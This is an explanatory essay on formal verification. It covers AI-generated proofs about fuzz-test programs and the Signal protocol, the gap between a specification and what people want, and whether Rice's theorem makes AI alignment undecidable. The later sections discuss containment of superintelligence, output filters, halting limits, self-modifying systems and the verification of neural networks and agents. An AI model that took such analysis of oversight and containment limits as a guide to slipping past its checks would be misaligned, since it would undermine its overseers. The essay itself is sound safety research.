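EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Fuzzing could not establish this, because it tests only a sample of inputs and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

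The proofs do not show that the libraries give correct outputs. An image decoder that turned every file into a black square would satisfy the same theorem. The proofs also do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or the different machine code that a compiler produces for other processors. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to patch a library before proving anything about it.

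Google DeepMind's project aimed to prove stronger properties of a single piece of software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents applied to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol for encrypted messages. One agent wrote specifications in Lean under human guidance. Others searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

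The theorems concern the program's machine code on 64-bit Arm processors. They cover the handshake that sets up a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing its keys. Among other things, they establish:

- **Authentication:** an attacker cannot pass as one of the participants.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the participants have exchanged new keys.

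*Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers verified a small compiled program that uses libsignal for two-person conversations, not the whole library. The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to a WIRED article that Schneier quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026).

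| Project | What people or AI proved | Main limits | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A kernel meets its specification | Listed assumptions, including correct hardware | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs do not crash | Inputs under 64 MB; modeled RISC-V and Linux | 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | A compiled Signal program has several security properties | Conversations between two people; modeled Arm processor | 6.5 million |

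Line counts are a poor measure of what these projects achieved. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure of 180 million, while one blogger puts it at a billion. For the Signal proofs, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives only "over three million lines". An AI system may also write a long proof where a person would have found a short one.

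Comparing four weeks with 20 person-years would also be misleading. The four weeks are elapsed time, not the total work of all the people and AI agents, and DeepMind built on proof tools that the seL4 researchers did not have. The theorems also differ. The seL4 researchers proved functional correctness, which implies the absence of many common programming errors, whereas a proof that a program does not crash establishes little about what it computes. Even so, proofs about 123 libraries would have been far too expensive if each had required years of expert work.

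AI systems also contribute to proofs of functional correctness. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs in Lean that new code in SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, is safe and correctly implements standard algorithms. Microsoft first released verified code for the algorithms SHA-3 and ML-KEM. AI agents wrote some of the proofs, which anyone can check independently.

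None of these projects conflicts with Rice's theorem, because each proof concerns particular programs.

### The specification gap

A checked proof establishes one theorem, and people still have to judge whether it is the theorem they need. The presentation by Lean describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing the result returns the original, provided that the original is no larger than the output limit. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it does not require the compressed data to be smaller or in a format that other programs can read. The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which provides some evidence about properties the theorem does not cover.

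The gap between a specification and what people want would remain even if verification were decidable, because a decision procedure could only check the program against the specification.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that this should change how people describe their results. A proof needs no human review, but the definitions in the theorem, the model of the machine and the proof checker all do. A mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless, because the proof is about every possible run. A bug report is about a single bad run, which anyone can reproduce. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved.

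Verifying machine code removes the need to trust a compiler or a model of C or Rust, and one processor model works for every programming language. But the part that must still be trusted can be large. Chaudhuri and colleagues put it at about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model for the Signal proofs, three times the length of seL4's C code.

Keles notes that seL4 and CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, still had bugs even though other researchers had reviewed their proofs at length and built further verified systems on them. By Keles's rough guess, AI may have increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and there are far too few experts to examine all of it in the same way.

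A dispute over cryptographic software shows this problem in practice. The company Cryspen publishes libraries that it has formally verified in part. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy, a bug in a low-level component made two of these libraries produce wrong results. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the consultancy reports five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. It calls the distinction between a bug in an internal component and a bug in the library technically accurate but misleading, because users received wrong results either way.

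Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), says that the company has always explained its assumptions to users and customers. But it also announces that Cryspen is rewriting its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. Both sides agree that proofs have limits, but they disagree about how openly Cryspen stated the limits of its own proofs.

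A program can similarly differ from a description of it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. The work led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find errors, but it does not establish that the package is correct. A proof about the description applies to the code only if the two match, and Claude wrote both the description and the properties to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, conclude that writing specifications and models is now harder than finding proofs.

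Some specifications are much easier to write than others. Keles contrasts a database, whose correct behavior people can define mathematically, with a user interface, whose correct behavior depends on taste and on what users expect. One can prove particular facts about an interface, such as that a button always responds, but there is no complete definition of a correct interface.

People can test a specification by trying to prove that programs with known faults satisfy it. DeepMind's researchers applied AlphaProof Code to old versions of Signal with vulnerabilities that its developers had long since fixed. According to Schneier's excerpt, the system identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not be verified. The specification therefore excludes at least these faults, but the test does not show whether it excludes kinds of attack that nobody has discovered yet.

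## Do these theorems rule out verifying an AI system?

Several papers argue from Rice's theorem that no general method can verify whether any given AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. This follows from the theorem because AI systems are programs. Some papers also conclude that general AI can never be certified safe, which does not follow.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

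*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) and its journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), assume that people have already defined good behavior. A program called a judge takes an input and the system's output, and answers true or false. For example, a judge might reject every reply that reveals a password. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. This property depends only on inputs and outputs, and some systems have it while others don't, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

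We can also show this directly. Take any machine M and input x, and consider two AI systems:

```
good(request):
    run M on x and ignore its output
    return an approved reply

bad(request):
    run M on x and ignore its output
    return a forbidden reply
```

Melo and colleagues use the first pattern, `good`, which has the property if M halts and lacks it if M runs forever. This works if an aligned system must answer every request, as in total correctness. If a system that never answers also counts as aligned, `good` is aligned whether or not M halts, so we need the second pattern, `bad`, which is aligned exactly when M never halts. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already used the second pattern, with a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. In both versions, a procedure that decided alignment for every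 system would decide the halting problem.

### Arbitrary programs and particular systems

CSER, a research center at the University of Cambridge, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Developers choose which system to build, and they may be able to prove something about it. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER accepts that a complex system may be very hard to predict in practice.

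Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued against this reply. They assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, must be able to simulate any Turing machine, so predicting it means predicting arbitrary programs. They also say that verification methods for restricted classes of programs cannot help, because such programs cannot solve problems as complex as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that solving the problems people care about does not require running them.

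The assumption does make one question undecidable even for a single system. Suppose an assistant runs any program a user sends it and returns the result. No procedure can decide, for every program a user might send, whether the assistant will return a forbidden reply. But it is easy to decide whether the assistant returns one for at least one program. It does, because a user can send a program that prints a forbidden reply. The developer can change the assistant so that it provably never returns one, as we show below.

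Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection. Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to any non-trivial property of a machine, but the theorem covers only properties of input-output behavior. The theorem alone therefore does not show that traits such as being intelligent or moral are undecidable. This objection doesn't affect the reduction with `bad`, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. Traits outside the theorem's scope can still be undecidable, such as whether a program halts when given its own text as input.

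### Systems built to be verified

Melo and colleagues propose that developers can still build aligned AI by starting from a finite set of components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so any finite stack of layers halts. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof of its properties. Like a total language, the method excludes some acceptable systems.

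Another of their proposals is a filter around the model:

```
safe(request):
    reply := model(request)
    if judge(request, reply):
        return reply
    else:
        return "I can't help with that"
```

Suppose the judge always halts and approves the refusal. Then `safe` never returns a forbidden reply, whatever `model` does, so it is partially correct for any model. If `model` also halts on every request, `safe` always returns an approved reply, so it is totally correct. The model can even be the assistant that runs any program a user sends, as long as those programs can affect the outside world only through the reply. So a system that can simulate every Turing machine can still be proved safe. The filter does not ensure that the system is useful, since a model that triggers the refusal every time also passes.

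Developers must limit every loop to guarantee that the system halts. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It may never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which needs its own limit. A judge that checks each reply separately may miss harm caused by a series of replies it approved.

Melo and colleagues suggest making the system halt with either a step counter or a reward that falls over time until stopping is always the better choice. The counter stops the system no matter what the model does. The reward guarantees halting only if the system maximizes it, and developers wanted to verify, among other things, whether a trained system pursues the goal they set.

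They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if inputs have a maximum length of L bits, because there are then fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ inputs, and a procedure can run the system on each one and consult the judge. It is false without a maximum length because, as we saw for total languages, no procedure can decide whether an always-halting program returns 0 on every input.

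### Arguments from 2026

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also disputes the claim that halting is enough. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. So even if we can check a property on each finite hardware configuration, no general method can check it on all of them. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the proposal to build systems from proven components, because a proof about one system can cover every size at once, as the proof for merge sort does.

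Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite their own code, with a computable rule that turns each version into the next. It follows from Rice's theorem that, for a large class of these rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. The paper also concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing, but a small example refutes this.

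In this example, a program is safe if it returns a positive number on every input, and the rule adds 2 to every even output and replaces every odd output with 0. A program that always returns 1 is safe, but its next version always returns 0, so the theorem covers this rule. If the first program always returns 2, later versions return 4, 6, 8 and so on. This proves that every version is safe, even though the behavior never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only certain kinds of self-modification. They could, for example, keep a filter like `safe` outside the part that the system can rewrite.

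Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. One part of the argument uses known results about how hard it is to verify neural networks, which we discuss below. The other part is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot tell an aligned system from one that misbehaves on an input it did not try.

Agarwal illustrates this with systems that have a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if that number is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so a verifier that tries no input there cannot distinguish them. But Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete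 and fast. The argument therefore limits testing rather than verification. Gumbau Mezquita's results about practical verifiers have the same weakness, because they cover only verifiers that observe a finite part of a system's behavior and never examine its code.

Agarwal also tried a real verifier on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier tracks intervals, like the abstract interpreter in the last section. It certified parts covering up to 49% of this region and failed on the larger parts tested. An exact method would do better, because each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of the pieces shows whether it meets the requirement.

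*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes its first theorem, about deciding whether a new version of an agent is an improvement, as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Its second theorem is about a task that looks easier. A search program receives the code of a program that proposes new versions, and must return an improvement if there is one. No search program can do this in every case. Suppose the proposer offers two versions that each run the search program on the proposer's code. Each version behaves badly if the search program picks it and well otherwise, so whichever version it picks is bad, and the other would have been an improvement. This result extends Rice's theorem, but the proposer in the proof has to contain the search program that evaluates its proposals.

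A theorem about all programs also doesn't automatically apply to a smaller class. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem "directly" to a class of agents, on the grounds that each agent's behavior is a computable function that may be undefined for some inputs. But every finite automaton also computes a function, and we can decide whether two automata are equivalent. To apply the theorem to a class, one must also show that the class contains the programs used in the theorem's proof, such as `good`.

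### Neural networks as finite functions

A neural network is a long calculation using numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. If its inputs have a maximum length and it stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, it computes a finite function, so all its input-output properties are decidable. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are of this kind because they read a limited amount of text at once, so Rice's theorem does not apply to a single reply. Trying every input is still infeasible, because a model that distinguishes 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces.

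Better methods use the network's structure. A common type of neuron, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. Once we know which sums are negative, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyze. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of negative and non-negative sums.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. Here, the question is whether some input violates the property, and the evidence is an on-off pattern that allows a violation. To see why the problem is hard, we can translate a logical formula into a network. Take "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", and write R(z) for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has inputs x and y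 between 0 and 1, and its output is

2 − R(1 − x − y) − R(x + y − 1) − t(x) − t(y), where t(x) = x − R(2x − 1).

The term t(x) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the first R is positive only when "x or y" is false, and the second only when "not x or not y" is false. So the output reaches 2 exactly when x and y make the formula true, as x = 0 and y = 1 do. The property "the output is always below 2" therefore fails exactly when the formula can be true. The same translation works for any number of "or" clauses joined by "and". Deciding whether such formulas can be true is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for verifying networks would imply P = NP.

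This is a worst-case result. Exact tools such as Reluplex and Marabou can take exponential time, but Agarwal describes them as practical for networks of moderate size, including embedded controllers. Faster tools bound the outputs over a limited region of inputs, but may fail to certify a safe network.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have rarely studied how to verify them. In theory a transformer can read text of any length, so a verifier can't list all its possible inputs. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves one result about such transformers and reports two others. The three results cover transformers that differ in how their attention mechanism passes information between positions in the text and in how precisely they store numbers.

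| System | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does some input violate a simple property? | NP-complete |
| Transformer that attends to one position at a time | Are two of them equivalent? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with fixed precision | Verification | at least NEXP-hard |
| Transformer with finite but unlimited precision | Verification | undecidable |

EXPSPACE contains the problems that a machine can decide with exponential memory, and NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time for checking the evidence. Both classes contain EXPTIME, so by the time hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time procedure solves the problems in the second and third rows. The last row applies to models with softmax attention, the kind that language models use, but not to models that store numbers with a fixed number of digits.

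### Networks with unlimited memory

In an AI agent, a surrounding program calls the model repeatedly, carries out its instructions, and lets it store notes and read them later. If the storage can always grow and the loop has no limit, such a system can simulate any Turing machine. The model only has to reproduce the machine's table of rules: given the current state and the scanned symbol, it returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The surrounding program then updates the storage. For the even-length machine in the first section, the model would need to learn only four cases.

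Undecidability therefore applies again to agents, even though each call to the network is a finite calculation. No procedure can decide, for every network in such a loop, whether the agent will ever take a forbidden action. If the network simulates a universal machine, no procedure can decide this even for one fixed agent across all the notes it might start with. Agarwal cites several papers that prove transformers Turing-complete under certain conditions.

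Any actual agent has finite storage, but as with ordinary computers, searching all its states is rarely practical. Developers can instead prove that the surrounding program has a certain property whatever the network returns, as with the filter.

### Specifying safe behavior

The undecidability proofs assume that somebody has defined what counts as harm or alignment. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose we can state a perfect set of control strategies in a programming language, and Melo and colleagues suppose we have a judge. Writing such a definition is a separate problem from checking whether a program meets it. The property "never reveals this password" is easy to specify but undecidable for programs in general. We could also run a small network on all its possible inputs and still disagree about which outputs are acceptable.

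*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes three difficulties with specifying alignment. People disagree about what an AI system should aim for. It is hard to find out what they want and to predict what an action will lead to. Their values also change over time, partly because of AI.

One of Großmann's examples is an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind to each other. This seemingly harmless help becomes dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction, and a judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell whether one does. In this sense, harm is not a semantic property, because the same program with the same outputs can be harmful or harmless depending on the world. A proof that the program is harmless would need assumptions about the world.

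Großmann accepts that narrow goals, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, can be specified and achieved under limited conditions. For example, a developer may be able to prove that an agent can delete files only in its own folder by verifying the program that carries out the agent's instructions. The proof would hold for any network the agent used, but it would not show that the agent deletes the right files.
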